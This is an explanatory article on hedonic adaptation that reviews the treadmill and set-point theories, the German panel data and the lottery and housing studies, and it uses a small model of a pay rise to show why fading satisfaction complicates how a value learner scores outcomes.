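# Hedonic adaptation: why satisfaction fades after a goal is reached, and what a value learner should make of it

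## What is hedonic adaptation?

Hedonic adaptation is the gradual weakening of the feelings caused by a lasting change in circumstances. For example, an employee whose salary goes up by a fifth notices the extra money for some weeks, when she sees the larger figure on her payslip or pays a bill without checking her balance first. Two years later, the money still arrives every month and buys the same things. She hardly thinks about it, although she would be furious if her employer took it back.

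Survey data show roughly this pattern. *The Anticipation and Adaptation Effects of Intra- and Interpersonal Wage Changes* traced the job satisfaction of German employees around a wage increase. Satisfaction was already higher a year before the increase. Afterwards the gain shrank, but part of it remained four years later, which the paper describes as partial adaptation. *Wage increases do not have a persistent effect on job satisfaction*, a University of Basel press release on the same work (almost 33,500 observations), makes the considerably stronger claim that the effect is nearly gone within four years.

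People adapt to misfortunes too. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), a much-cited review chapter, covers evidence on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability, as well as four kinds of good fortune: food, erotic images, increases in wealth and cosmetic surgery. Adaptation to gains is puzzling in a way that adaptation to misfortunes isn't, because people seek gains.

### What it is easily confused with

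Satiation is the drop in enjoyment that comes from consuming the same thing again and again, as with the tenth bite of a cake. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, uses the word broadly enough to take in adaptation as well, so the terms overlap in the literature. They are worth keeping apart, because satiation usually wears off during a break. Redden describes people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation at all; a week's gap was enough. (Recovery can be slower. Listeners who had heard the chorus of a favourite song twenty times had barely recovered three weeks later.)

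*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) provides a cleaner test, with separate equations for satiation and for habituation, its term for the rise of the standard against which a person judges consumption. Suppose someone consumes one unit in the first period and nothing in the second. The second period's utility is zero under satiation alone, but negative under habituation alone, because the person has got used to having something. Satiation explains why a heavy lunch makes a person want less dinner, but it doesn't fit a higher salary, which doesn't make anyone want less salary.

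Diminishing marginal utility depends on amounts, not time. A second car adds less to a household than the first, even if both arrive on the same day. Adaptation is a change in how the same car feels over time, such as between the first month and the thirtieth. The two can easily occur together. An extra ten thousand a year probably pleases a rich person less than a poor one on the first day, and then the pleasure fades for both. This is one reason a comparison of rich and poor people at a single date can't measure adaptation.

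Satisfaction can also fade because a passing event has ended, as when a good mood goes after a holiday. This isn't hedonic adaptation, which *Hedonic Adaptation to Positive and Negative Experiences* (Lyubomirsky, 2011) restricts to stimuli that are constant or repeated. In its example, a homeowner adapts to a new mansion for as long as the mansion stays the same, and if she adds a tennis court, a new process begins. Similarly, a sacked worker adapts to unemployment only while he remains out of work. Many "lasting" changes don't meet this condition because they decay by themselves. If satisfaction falls because a car has aged or inflation has reduced the value of a pay rise, the cause is worse circumstances, not adaptation.

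### From colour vision to the treadmill

The idea began in the study of perception. The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory from the 1930s onwards, at first to explain colour vision. Edwards (2018) traces its spread into psychology and eventually economics in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*. The adaptation level is the level of a stimulus that feels neutral. A suitcase feels light after a morning of lifting crates but heavy after a morning of lifting envelopes. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that the neutral level in Helson's formula depends on a weighted geometric mean of all past stimuli, so each new stimulus shifts it slightly towards its own level. Economists tend to speak of a reference point or reference level, meaning a standard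 that shifts with what a person has had and against which present circumstances feel good or bad.

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness. If people feel pleasure when things are better than their adaptation level, and good things raise that level, then the pleasure from each gain fades, and lasting happiness would require endless new improvements. They called this the hedonic treadmill. The strong form of the claim is that adaptation is complete, so no gain raises happiness permanently. Brickman and Campbell's reasoning led them to some odd conclusions, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

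Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, compare hedonic adaptation to the way people stop noticing a smell. They explain that, on this theory, people keep pursuing goals because they wrongly expect the next one to make them happier. A 1978 comparison of lottery winners with accident victims made the idea of a hedonic treadmill famous. In 1996 Lykken and Tellegen, who worked with data on twins, supplied the term "set point" for the level of happiness to which a person supposedly returns after good or bad events.

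Frederick and Loewenstein loosened the theory by allowing that some things are good or bad in themselves, regardless of a person's past experience. A new romance, for example, would please someone however many they had had before. Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguished two ways a feeling can weaken. The neutral level can shift, so that a new salary becomes normal but a Christmas bonus on top of it still delights. Or the person can become less sensitive, so that both the salary and the bonus bring little pleasure. Psychologists disagree about whether this loss of sensitivity counts as adaptation, and some use the word only for a shift in the neutral level.

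### Feelings, judgements and two kinds of utility

"Satisfaction" covers several things that can change independently. Affect is moods and emotions as they occur. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, which surveys usually collect as a number from 0 to 10. The employee with the pay rise may rate her life 8 and still spend most working days tense. Diener and colleagues plotted survey answers by age and found that, over part of the lifespan, older people reported less positive affect but more satisfaction with work and home. A study that finds fading in affect has therefore not shown that life satisfaction fades, or the reverse.

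Economists distinguish experienced utility from decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it. For the pay rise, this is whatever the employee feels because of it, month by month. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in choice, which an observer infers from what people choose or would give up for it. For the pay rise, an observer could infer it from the overtime the employee was willing to work to get it.

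Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists followed him. Later economists gradually dropped that meaning and used the word only for the weight an outcome has in choice. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, give the two standard reasons for the change. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, since a rational agent who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it, and so their choices already show what pleases them most. Bentham would have had some sympathy with the second reason, since he was willing to count two pleasures as equal if a person was indifferent between them, as Read (2024) points out in *Back to Kahneman*.

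Kahneman and colleagues wanted to restore the older sense of utility, and they disputed both reasons for abandoning it. They argued that pleasure is no more private than loudness or warmth, which psychologists have long measured, and that different people's reports of it follow similar curves. Patients in a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. For another 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and a score based on those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments.

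They countered the second reason with the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good, but anyone who watched him use them would see that one is worse.

People without amnesia also misremember their experiences. The colonoscopy patients judged the procedure largely by its worst and final moments, and its length made almost no difference. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients milder than what came before, and the patients who had it judged the whole procedure less harshly. Since people generally choose to repeat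 the episode they remember as better, they can end up choosing more pain. This evidence comes from short episodes, many of them unpleasant, and Kahneman and colleagues call it illustrative. It shows that the two utilities can differ, but not how much they differ for something like a pay rise, where people's errors in predicting their own feelings probably matter more than errors of memory.

Kahneman and colleagues also limit the use of experienced utility to cases where "a separate value judgment" identifies it as a relevant standard. Read asked what such a judgement would require. One of his answers was independence, meaning that an episode should add the same amount of utility to any life that includes it. He could not think of an example. Adaptation illustrates the difficulty, because this year's salary sets the standard for next year's, so the utility of a year's pay depends on earlier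 pay.

This is a practical problem for a value learner, a system that estimates what people value from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the estimate. It may store the estimate as a reward function, a rule for scoring states or outcomes. The employee worked hard for her rise and wouldn't give it up, which suggests that the rise should score high, but three years later she rates her job only slightly higher than she did before it, which suggests a low score.

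### A small model

Some arithmetic makes the puzzle easier to handle. The model here is an illustration, with numbers chosen to come out round. Let x stand for a person's circumstances, r for her reference level and h for experienced utility:

h = w·x + (1 − w)(x − r)

The first term depends on what she has, the second on how far it exceeds what she is used to. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effect that lasts. After each period the reference level moves some of the way towards her circumstances:

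new r = r + a·(x − r)

Here a is the adaptation rate, the share of the gap between circumstances and reference level that closes in each period.

The rule for r is Frederick and Loewenstein's equation for the adaptation level, which Baucells and Sarin also use. With a = 1 the reference level is last period's circumstances, and with a = 0 it never moves. (The equation doesn't support Luhmann and Intelisano's statement that with a = 0 a person compares each stimulus with the mean of all earlier ones.) The formula for h is a simplification. It has w·x where Frederick and Loewenstein have a fixed constant. *Reference Dependent Preferences and the Impact of Wage Increases on Job Satisfaction* (2005) is a closer precedent, because its utility function rises with both the wage and wage increases.

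When the employee gets her rise, her circumstances x go from 0 to 10, where 0 means her old salary, not zero pay. Her reference level r starts at 0. With a = 0.5 and w = 0.2, h in the first period is 0.2·10 + 0.8·(10 − 0) = 10. The reference level then closes half the gap and reaches 5, so h falls to 2 + 0.8·5 = 6. Closing half of the remaining gap takes r to 7.5 and h to 4. The last two columns show the same calculation for the extreme values of w.

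| Periods since the rise | r | h with w = 0.2 | h with w = 0 | h with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 3 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 10 |
| in the long run | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

When w = 0, only the gap between circumstances and the reference level matters, so the gain disappears completely as the gap closes. This is the full treadmill. When w = 1, the reference level drops out of the formula, so the rise feels as good in the tenth year as on the first day, whatever the value of a. In general, after t periods, h = 10·[w + (1 − w)(1 − a)^t], which is 2 + 8·0.5^t in the middle case.

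The model also accounts for the fury. Suppose r has climbed to 10 and the employer then cancels the rise. Her circumstances return to their starting value of 0, but h is now 0.8·(0 − 10) = −8, so the salary that used to feel neutral is now painful.

When h is zero, the person is at their own usual level, which need not be a neutral mood. Diener and colleagues report that most people are on the happy side of neutral most of the time. The model is linear in x, so it has no diminishing marginal utility, and it also leaves out satiation and loss of sensitivity. It does not include the pleasure of expecting a pay rise or of getting a bigger one than one's colleagues, although the German wage data show signs of both.

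The parameter a is how fast the feeling fades, and w is how much of it stays. They are harder to separate in data than in theory. A person on the full treadmill (w = 0) who adapts slowly (a = 0.29) has h values of 10, 7.1, 5.0, 3.6 and 2.5. After four periods her h matches that of the employee in the table, but the employee will keep a fifth of the original gain for good and she will keep none of hers. The two would be hard to tell apart in a survey that has noisy answers and stops following people after four years.

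## Do people return to a fixed level of happiness?

### The lottery winners and the accident victims

Popular accounts of the hedonic treadmill usually trace back to *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared three groups of people in Illinois. Twenty-two had won at least $50,000 in the state lottery. Twenty-nine were patients at a rehabilitation institute who had been paralysed in accidents, 11 in the legs and 18 in all four limbs. The other 22 were controls who lived in roughly the same areas as the winners. The wins and accidents had all happened within about the previous eighteen months.

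Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5 at three times: before the event (for the controls, six months earlier), now, and in a couple of years. They also rated how much pleasure they took in ordinary things such as talking with a friend, watching television or eating breakfast. The averages were:

| | Lottery winners | Controls | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness before | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
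| Happiness now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Happiness expected | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Everyday pleasures | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in ordinary things. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, but their average was still above the middle of the scale, and the three researchers remarked that the victims "did not appear nearly as unhappy as might be expected".

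That remark compares the victims with other people's expectations, and retellings have tended to lose the gap between the victims and the controls. Diener and colleagues recalculated the gap as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. It puts the average control above roughly three quarters of the accident victims. Some retellings go further. Preaching Today's *Accident Victims Happier Than Lottery Winners*, a summary for people writing sermons, has a heading that reverses the result. (The victims did score slightly higher than the winners on everyday pleasures, which may be where the heading came from.)

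The finding about the winners is also weaker than its reputation. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study to answer "No" to whether a lottery can buy happiness. But each group had only 22 people, so the study could easily have missed a fair-sized effect. If answers varied as much as Diener and colleagues' recalculation implies, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from half a point in the controls' favour to almost a whole point in the winners'. Many people also declined to take part. World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* gives non-response as 48% among the winners and 15% among the victims, and nobody knows how happy the missing winners were.

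Even a much larger study of this design couldn't show a return to baseline, because it doesn't measure happiness before the event. Brickman and his co-authors interviewed people once, afterwards, and had only their memories of what came before. The accident victims remembered a happier past than the other participants did, which the researchers interpreted as idealisation. We also can't safely assume that the victims had been as happy as the controls before their accidents. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) suggest in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that extraverts may be more exposed to the activities that cause spinal injuries. In that case, the victims may have been happier than average before their accidents, and the comparison would understate their loss.

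### The case for a set point

Twin research gives the idea of a fixed level much better support. *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (Lykken and Tellegen, 1996) used a well-being questionnaire completed by several thousand middle-aged twins. Social class, education, family income, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variance in well-being, while genetic differences accounted for 44% to 52%.

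Lykken and Tellegen also estimated how much of the lasting variation in happiness between people is genetic. One answer to a questionnaire mixes a person's usual level with whatever happened that month, so they retested smaller groups after 4.5 and 10 years. Suppose women's scores correlate at 0.50 with their own scores ten years later, and at 0.40 with their identical twins' scores ten years later. Then about half of the variance is stable. If identical twins resemble each other only because of their genes, genes account for 0.40 out of 0.50, or 80%, of the stable part. Lykken and Tellegen estimated that the figure "approaches 80%". Lykken later wrote in Times Higher Education that a retest of 130 identical pairs after nine years put it near 100%, because one twin's old score predicted the other's new score as well as the other's own old score did.

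The theory built on this is that a person's set point depends mostly on genes, and that events push people above or below it only for a while. Lykken put the limit at six months, after which "even marked highs or lows will have dissipated". This would explain why circumstances predict happiness so poorly. Diener and colleagues cite a review in which objective health correlated with happiness at only 0.08, and an older finding that all demographic variables together predicted less than a fifth of the variance. People's answers are also fairly stable. In an Australian panel, life satisfaction correlated at 0.43 with its level eight years earlier.

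### What heritability leaves open

None of this rules out lasting effects of circumstances. Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in one population at one time, that goes with differences in their genes. Something that raised everyone's happiness by a point would leave heritability unchanged. Height is about as heritable as the stable part of happiness in the twin data, yet average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the twentieth century as children ate better and had fewer illnesses. Lykken came to reject the idea that trying to be happier is like trying to be taller, calling it "mistaken" in *Happiness* (Lykken and Csikszentmihalyi, 2001).

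A circumstance can also explain a small share of the variance and still have a very large effect on the people it applies to, if there are few of them. Suppose 2% of a population has a severe disability that permanently lowers their life satisfaction by 1.2 standard deviations. Disability then accounts for about 0.02 × 0.98 × 1.2², or just under 3%, of the variance. This is within the 3% ceiling Lykken and Tellegen found for the circumstances they studied, even though one person in fifty is permanently much less satisfied with life.

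The 80% figure has another problem as evidence about change, because it is a share of only the variance that stays the same between two tests. If a man loses his job between the tests and never recovers his old level of happiness, his drop weakens the correlation between the two tests and is counted as unstable variance. The calculation therefore leaves out the cases that would count against a fixed set point.

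Genes can also work through circumstances. Lykken thought that they mostly affect the mind indirectly, through the experiences people have and the surroundings they seek out, and that people can resist or redirect such tendencies. He ended his Times Higher Education article with "happy is as happy does", which suggests he did not think genes alone determine happiness.

*Malleability and Intentional Activities* reports a test with identical twins. Røysamb and colleagues picked out people who scored above 8.5 out of 10 on two occasions six years apart. Their averages were 9.25 and 9.22, while their twins averaged 8.4 and 8.34. Because identical twins have the same genes, this suggests that something else led them to different but steady levels. Some of the gap, however, comes from the selection, since the twins of people chosen for high scores will score lower on average. And a steady group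 average doesn't show that each twin's score was steady.

### Five revisions

Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but proposed five changes to the treadmill theory:

1. The level people return to is above neutral. In one international survey, 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy.
2. The level differs from person to person, partly because of inborn temperament.
3. One person can have several levels, for pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction. Areas of life can come apart too. Over eight years in the Australian panel, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at only 0.48.
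4. The level can change. Fujita and Diener followed Germans for 17 years and found that 24% differed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% by about two standard deviations or more.
5. People differ in how fast and how fully they adapt, even to the same event.

A defender of the treadmill theory could accept much of this, because someone with three set points, all positive and inherited, still couldn't raise any of them. It would be harder for them to accept that the level can move and that people differ in how far they adapt. A few of the 24% would have passed the significance test by chance, and the cause of a shift over 17 years remains unknown. But the strong form of the theory allows no lasting shifts at all. To find out whether events cause such shifts, researchers need to observe the same people before and after those events.

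### Following the same people

Clark and colleagues used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey in which the same people answer the same questions every year. They analyzed over 130,000 life satisfaction ratings from West Germany between 1984 and 2003. The panel recorded over 2,000 marriages and a similar number of entries into unemployment, but only 123 men who lost a spouse.

They compared each person with himself or herself by giving everyone a separate constant in a statistical model of life satisfaction. This way, if cheerful people are more likely to marry, their cheerfulness isn't mistaken for an effect of marriage. They then estimated a separate effect for the first year after the event, the second year, and so on, with a last category for five years or more. These effects should be about equal if there is no adaptation, and the later ones should be indistinguishable from zero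 if adaptation is complete. A second model did the same for the four years before the event. The main results are below, in points on the 0 to 10 scale, with men's figures before women's.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
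| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Death of spouse | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

The effect of marriage largely fits the treadmill theory. The gain in satisfaction peaks around the wedding and is gone by the third year, even among couples who stay together, since people who separated or divorced were no longer counted in the marriage categories. The death of a spouse lowers satisfaction by a full point in the first year, the largest effect in the table, but most of that loss disappears within two years. Clark and colleagues concluded that people adapted completely to every event except unemployment.

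"Complete" here means that the statistical tests did not reject complete adaptation, which is a weaker claim when the sample is small. The estimate for widowers in the third year is −0.27 with a standard error of 0.18, so it is consistent with both a full recovery and a remaining loss of about 0.6 points.

Unemployment is the clear exception for men. Those who stayed out of work were about as dissatisfied in their fifth year as in their first. The table understates their loss because its after-the-event figures for unemployment use people outside the labour force, such as students, as the comparison. Having a job added 0.23 points to men's satisfaction relative to that group, so a man in his first year of unemployment was almost a point below his level in work. Women seemed to adapt somewhat after four years, but the last figure for them rests on just 33 answers, and the corresponding figure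 for men on 70. The few people who stay unemployed that long are also unlikely to be typical.

Diener and colleagues say that unemployment seems to do lasting harm even to people who find new jobs, and they describe this as unexplained. But in the layoff figures in the table, a past layoff made no lasting difference once Clark and colleagues had allowed for whether people currently had a job. Some of those laid off presumably found new work at once, though, and were hardly unemployed at all.

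The strongest evidence against complete adaptation comes from disability, which was not among the six events. Lucas used two national panels to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after the onset of a disability. Diener and colleagues report that those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level, with very little recovery. Unlike the 1978 study, these studies had measurements from before the event. However, hedonic adaptation applies to constant circumstances, and some disabilities get worse with time. A continuing fall in health could cancel out a good deal of adaptation.

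### When does "before" begin?

People's satisfaction often starts to change well before a major life event. In the German data, men were less satisfied up to four years before a divorce, and women were half a point less satisfied in the year before their husbands died, presumably because many of the husbands were already ill. Some of this is anticipation, as when an engaged couple looks forward to the wedding. In other cases the official date comes late in the process, as with divorce, where the marriage has usually gone wrong long before.

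The result depends on the choice of baseline. Men were already 0.32 points above their usual level in the year before they married, and 0.31 above it in the first year of marriage. A researcher who used the last year of single life as the baseline would conclude that marriage doesn't make men happier, even at the start.

Whether divorce appears to lower or raise life satisfaction can depend on the baseline chosen. A man might rate his life 7.0 when his marriage is sound, 6.5 in its final year and 6.8 five years after the divorce. His rating is then 0.2 points lower than in the good years but 0.3 points higher than in the final year.

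Studies disagree about whether people adapt to divorce, probably in part because they measure recovery from different baselines. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) lists divorce among the events with lasting effects, based on Lucas's own analysis of a German panel. Clark and colleagues used the same panel and found full adaptation, with people who had divorced five or more years earlier more satisfied than before. Their model for the years after an event has no separate terms for the years leading up to it, so their baseline includes the miserable end of the marriage. The two analyses also differ in their statistical methods and in what they hold constant, which may explain some of the disagreement.

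Estimates of how long people take to recover from bereavement also differ. Clark and colleagues estimated about two years, while Lucas found that widows and widowers took about seven years to come within 0.15 points of their old level.

Researchers can also compare a person's satisfaction with what it would have been without the event, rather than with that person's own past. Satisfaction may change with age whether or not someone marries, and if it falls, a husband who is as satisfied as he was ten years ago is better off than he would have been as a bachelor. The choice of baseline may be why researchers disagree even about marriage. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anusic and colleagues found full adaptation to some events but lasting changes after others, with marriage and unemployment as the two examples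 of lasting change. Almost everyone agrees that the change after unemployment lasts.

### Averages and individuals

Individuals' satisfaction can change a lot even when the average change is close to zero. For marriage, Lucas reports that the average lasting change was very small, but its standard deviation was about 1 point on the 0 to 10 scale. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 30% of people shifted by between half a point and a point, up or down, and another 32% by more than a point. Diener and colleagues report that the people who reacted most positively to their marriage tended to remain above their old level many years later, while others declined after the wedding and stayed lower, which offset those gains in the average. People with low satisfaction beforehand gained most, possibly because the others already had plenty of company and support.

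Marriage did not cause all of this variation. Over ten years people also change jobs, fall ill and have children, so their satisfaction would have diverged somewhat even if they had stayed single. Still, the variation is hard to reconcile with an automatic process that returns everybody to a personal set point, as the body returns to 37 degrees after a fever.

People who go through an event also differ beforehand from those who don't. Lucas found that people who later divorced were less satisfied even before they married. This earlier difference accounted for about half of the usual gap in satisfaction between married and divorced people, and lasting change accounted for the other half.

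### What is left of the treadmill

Recent work still doesn't support the strong claim that people return to a fixed level of happiness. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) sums up the evidence by distinguishing independent events, which people have no part in causing, from dependent ones such as divorce or job loss. People tend to recover from independent events, whereas dependent ones may shift their baseline. The paper also acknowledges that low satisfaction makes dependent events more likely, so the influence runs both ways. The distinction fits bereavement well enough but fits severe disability badly, since many people become disabled through no doing of their own and don't recover their old level of satisfaction.

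The best recent evidence of fast and complete recovery concerns mood. In *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, Greyling and Rossouw (2024) scored the emotional tone of tweets from ten countries. The tone dropped when lockdowns began and again when Russia invaded Ukraine, and each time it returned to its previous level within two to three weeks. But none of the ten countries was a party to the war, and people on Twitter change the subject quickly, so a country's tweets can recover while many of its inhabitants are still unhappy about the lockdown.

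The hedonic treadmill is therefore false as a general law, because not everyone adapts completely to every lasting change. The average man who stays unemployed does not, and neither does the average person with a severe disability. In the model of the pay rise, w (the share of an effect that lasts) would be close to 0 for the average marriage and not far below 1 for a man's unemployment. Adaptation is still common, however. People's satisfaction is fairly stable over many years, and after several major events the average person returns most or all of the way to their earlier level.

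The treadmill theory was mainly supposed to show that gains are futile, but the family evidence on gains is thin. The German table includes only two, marriage and the birth of a child. The average boost from each is gone by the third year, which fits the theory. But raising a three-year-old is very different from caring for a newborn, so parents who have lost their initial joy may be responding to new demands rather than adapting to an unchanged situation. Marriage is therefore the only reasonably clean case, and even there many people ended up lastingly happier or less happy than they had been before.

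## Do gains in income and housing satisfy for long?

Researchers can test whether gains in satisfaction last more easily with money and housing than with marriage, because lotteries sometimes assign money and houses by chance. They can then compare winners with losers and be fairly confident that the prize caused any difference. Two large studies have done this. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, but slum dwellers in Latin America who won houses seem to have lost more than half of their gain between the sixteenth and twenty-fourth months.

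### Swedish lottery winners

In autumn 2016, Statistics Sweden posted a questionnaire to several thousand people whose lottery draws had taken place 5 to 22 years earlier. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analysed 3,362 responses. The covering letter didn't mention lotteries, so people had no particular reason to think about their win as they answered. The economists had published their analysis plan before seeing any data, which kept them from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one.

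People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ from other people in other ways, so the study compared each player only with others who had the same chances. In one lottery, it matched every big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month. In the other two, scratch-card winners went on a television show where a second draw decided their prize, and the study compared people who drew larger and smaller prizes from the same set. Most of the information comes from prizes between $100,000 and $800,000 after tax.

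| Outcome | Effect of $100,000, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

The effect on life satisfaction is small, about 0.07 points per $100,000 on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. By comparison, German men lost 0.76 points in their first year of unemployment. But $100,000 spread over twenty years is only about $6,000 a year, and Lindqvist and colleagues found that the effect was about as large as the ordinary difference in life satisfaction between Swedes whose incomes differ by that much.

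The effects on happiness (one question, also from 0 to 10) and mental health (twelve questions about the previous two weeks) were about a third as large as ordinary income differences would suggest, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Both were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. The intervals in the table overlap, but the same people answered all the questions, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate intervals suggest. (The 1978 study of Illinois winners, rescaled to $100,000, gives almost the same figure for happiness, 0.014, with a larger margin of error.)

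The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, the effect of $100,000 was 0.058 standard deviations, larger than the overall figure. When the economists grouped winners by years since the draw, only the effect on satisfaction with finances shrank with time. The effects on the other three outcomes grew, if anything. The year in which people won wasn't random, so early and late winners may differ in other ways. Still, the winners gradually spent their money, and one would expect some fading from that alone.

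The main limitation is that nobody answered the survey within five years of winning. The study rules out complete adaptation, but it can't show whether winners were much more satisfied at first.

### New houses in the slums

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied 74 slum settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay where a charity called TECHO was building houses for the poorest families. TECHO couldn't afford a house for all of them, so it drew lots within each settlement to choose who got one. Each house had 18 square metres of floor, raised to keep out damp and floods, with walls of insulated pine or aluminium and a tin roof, but no bathroom, kitchen or running water. It cost less than $1,000, of which the family paid a tenth. The houses were still a big improvement for people who had mostly been living on dirt floors between walls of cardboard,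 tin or plastic.

TECHO offered a house to 57% of the 2,373 eligible households, and over 85% of those took it. Most of those that didn't couldn't afford their share of the cost.

The researchers did only one follow-up survey after the houses were built, so they couldn't track a decline in any family's satisfaction. Instead, they compared settlements where TECHO had built at different times. At the follow-up, the houses were on average 24 months old in the first-phase settlements and 16 months old in the second-phase ones. Within each settlement, the gap in satisfaction between families who had been offered a house and families who had lost the draw measures the effect of the offer at that point. The gap was 20 percentage points in the second-phase settlements but only 8 in the first-phase ones. If the two sets of settlements were otherwise alike, the gain in satisfaction shrank by 12 points,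 or 60%, between month 16 and month 24.

In the study's notation, a household's chance of being satisfied is

satisfaction = settlement average + γ₁·(offered a house) + γ₂·(offered a house, in the first phase)

with γ₁ = 0.20 and γ₂ = −0.12. A γ₂ of zero would mean no fading, and a γ₂ of −0.20 would mean that the gain had disappeared. The table shows the percentage of households who were satisfied or very satisfied, with the two middle columns calculated from these estimates.

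| Satisfied with | No offer | Offer, 16 months | Offer, 24 months | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53 | 73 | 61 | 60% |
| Floor | 37 | 57 | 52 | 25% |
| Walls | 30 | 59 | 43 | 55% |
| Roof | 32 | 61 | 49 | 41% |
| Protection from rain | 29 | 54 | 42 | 48% |

The estimate of 60% is imprecise. The 12-point loss has a standard error of 5 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 2 points to about 22. Galiani and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that the whole gain had disappeared by month 24, but only just (p = 0.04). On a second measure, which uses all four possible answers instead of just "satisfied or not", the gain fell by about half, from 0.48 standard deviations to 0.25.

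Interviewers looked at the houses and found that floors, roofs and windows had held up, so disrepair is an unlikely explanation for the fading satisfaction. Walls are a partial exception, because the families' advantage in rooms with good walls was 20 points in the newer settlements and 14 in the older ones, and satisfaction with walls also faded a lot. Income and possessions were no worse in the older settlements, so they don't seem to explain it either. In El Salvador, the researchers counted 84 missing answers from families without a house as "satisfied", which could have distorted the results. Without those answers the gain is 26 points and the loss 16.5, so the share lost is about the same.

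The two sets of settlements may not have been comparable, since chance did not decide where building started first. They looked alike beforehand, when 27% of households in each set were satisfied with their quality of life. By the follow-up, the share among families not offered a house had risen to 53%, or about 48% without the filled-in answers. Something other than the houses was therefore making people in these settlements more satisfied. Comparing neighbours with each other allows for this, but if families without an offer had gained more in the settlements where building started first, part of the shrinking gap would come from those families catching up.

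The later journal version of *The Half-Life of Happiness* adds a forecast that the effect will disappear entirely after 28 months. The forecast is extrapolated from a model in which the effect decays by 20% a month. The survey covers houses that were 24 months old on average, and its two averages cannot determine how the gain fades over time. If satisfaction falls in a straight line, the gain runs out at about 29 months, close to the forecast. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion every month, a quarter of what it was at month 16 remains at month 28. If part of the gain is permanent, as in the model of the pay rise with w = 0.2, it never disappears completely.

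### Pay rises and house moves

Surveys that follow ordinary people through changes in income and housing give mixed results. Galiani and colleagues cite two German studies. Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2010) found that people adapted completely to a change in income within four years. Nakazato, Schimmack and Oishi (2010) found that people who had moved to a better home remained more satisfied with their housing five years later, but that the move had no effect on their life satisfaction.

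A higher salary often comes with longer hours or a more demanding job, and people tend to move house around other life changes, such as having a baby. If the extra work gets more tiring over the years, satisfaction will fall even if people have not adapted to the money. The German study of wage increases also found that part of the gain in job satisfaction remained after four years. Both points weaken the claim that people adapt completely to income.

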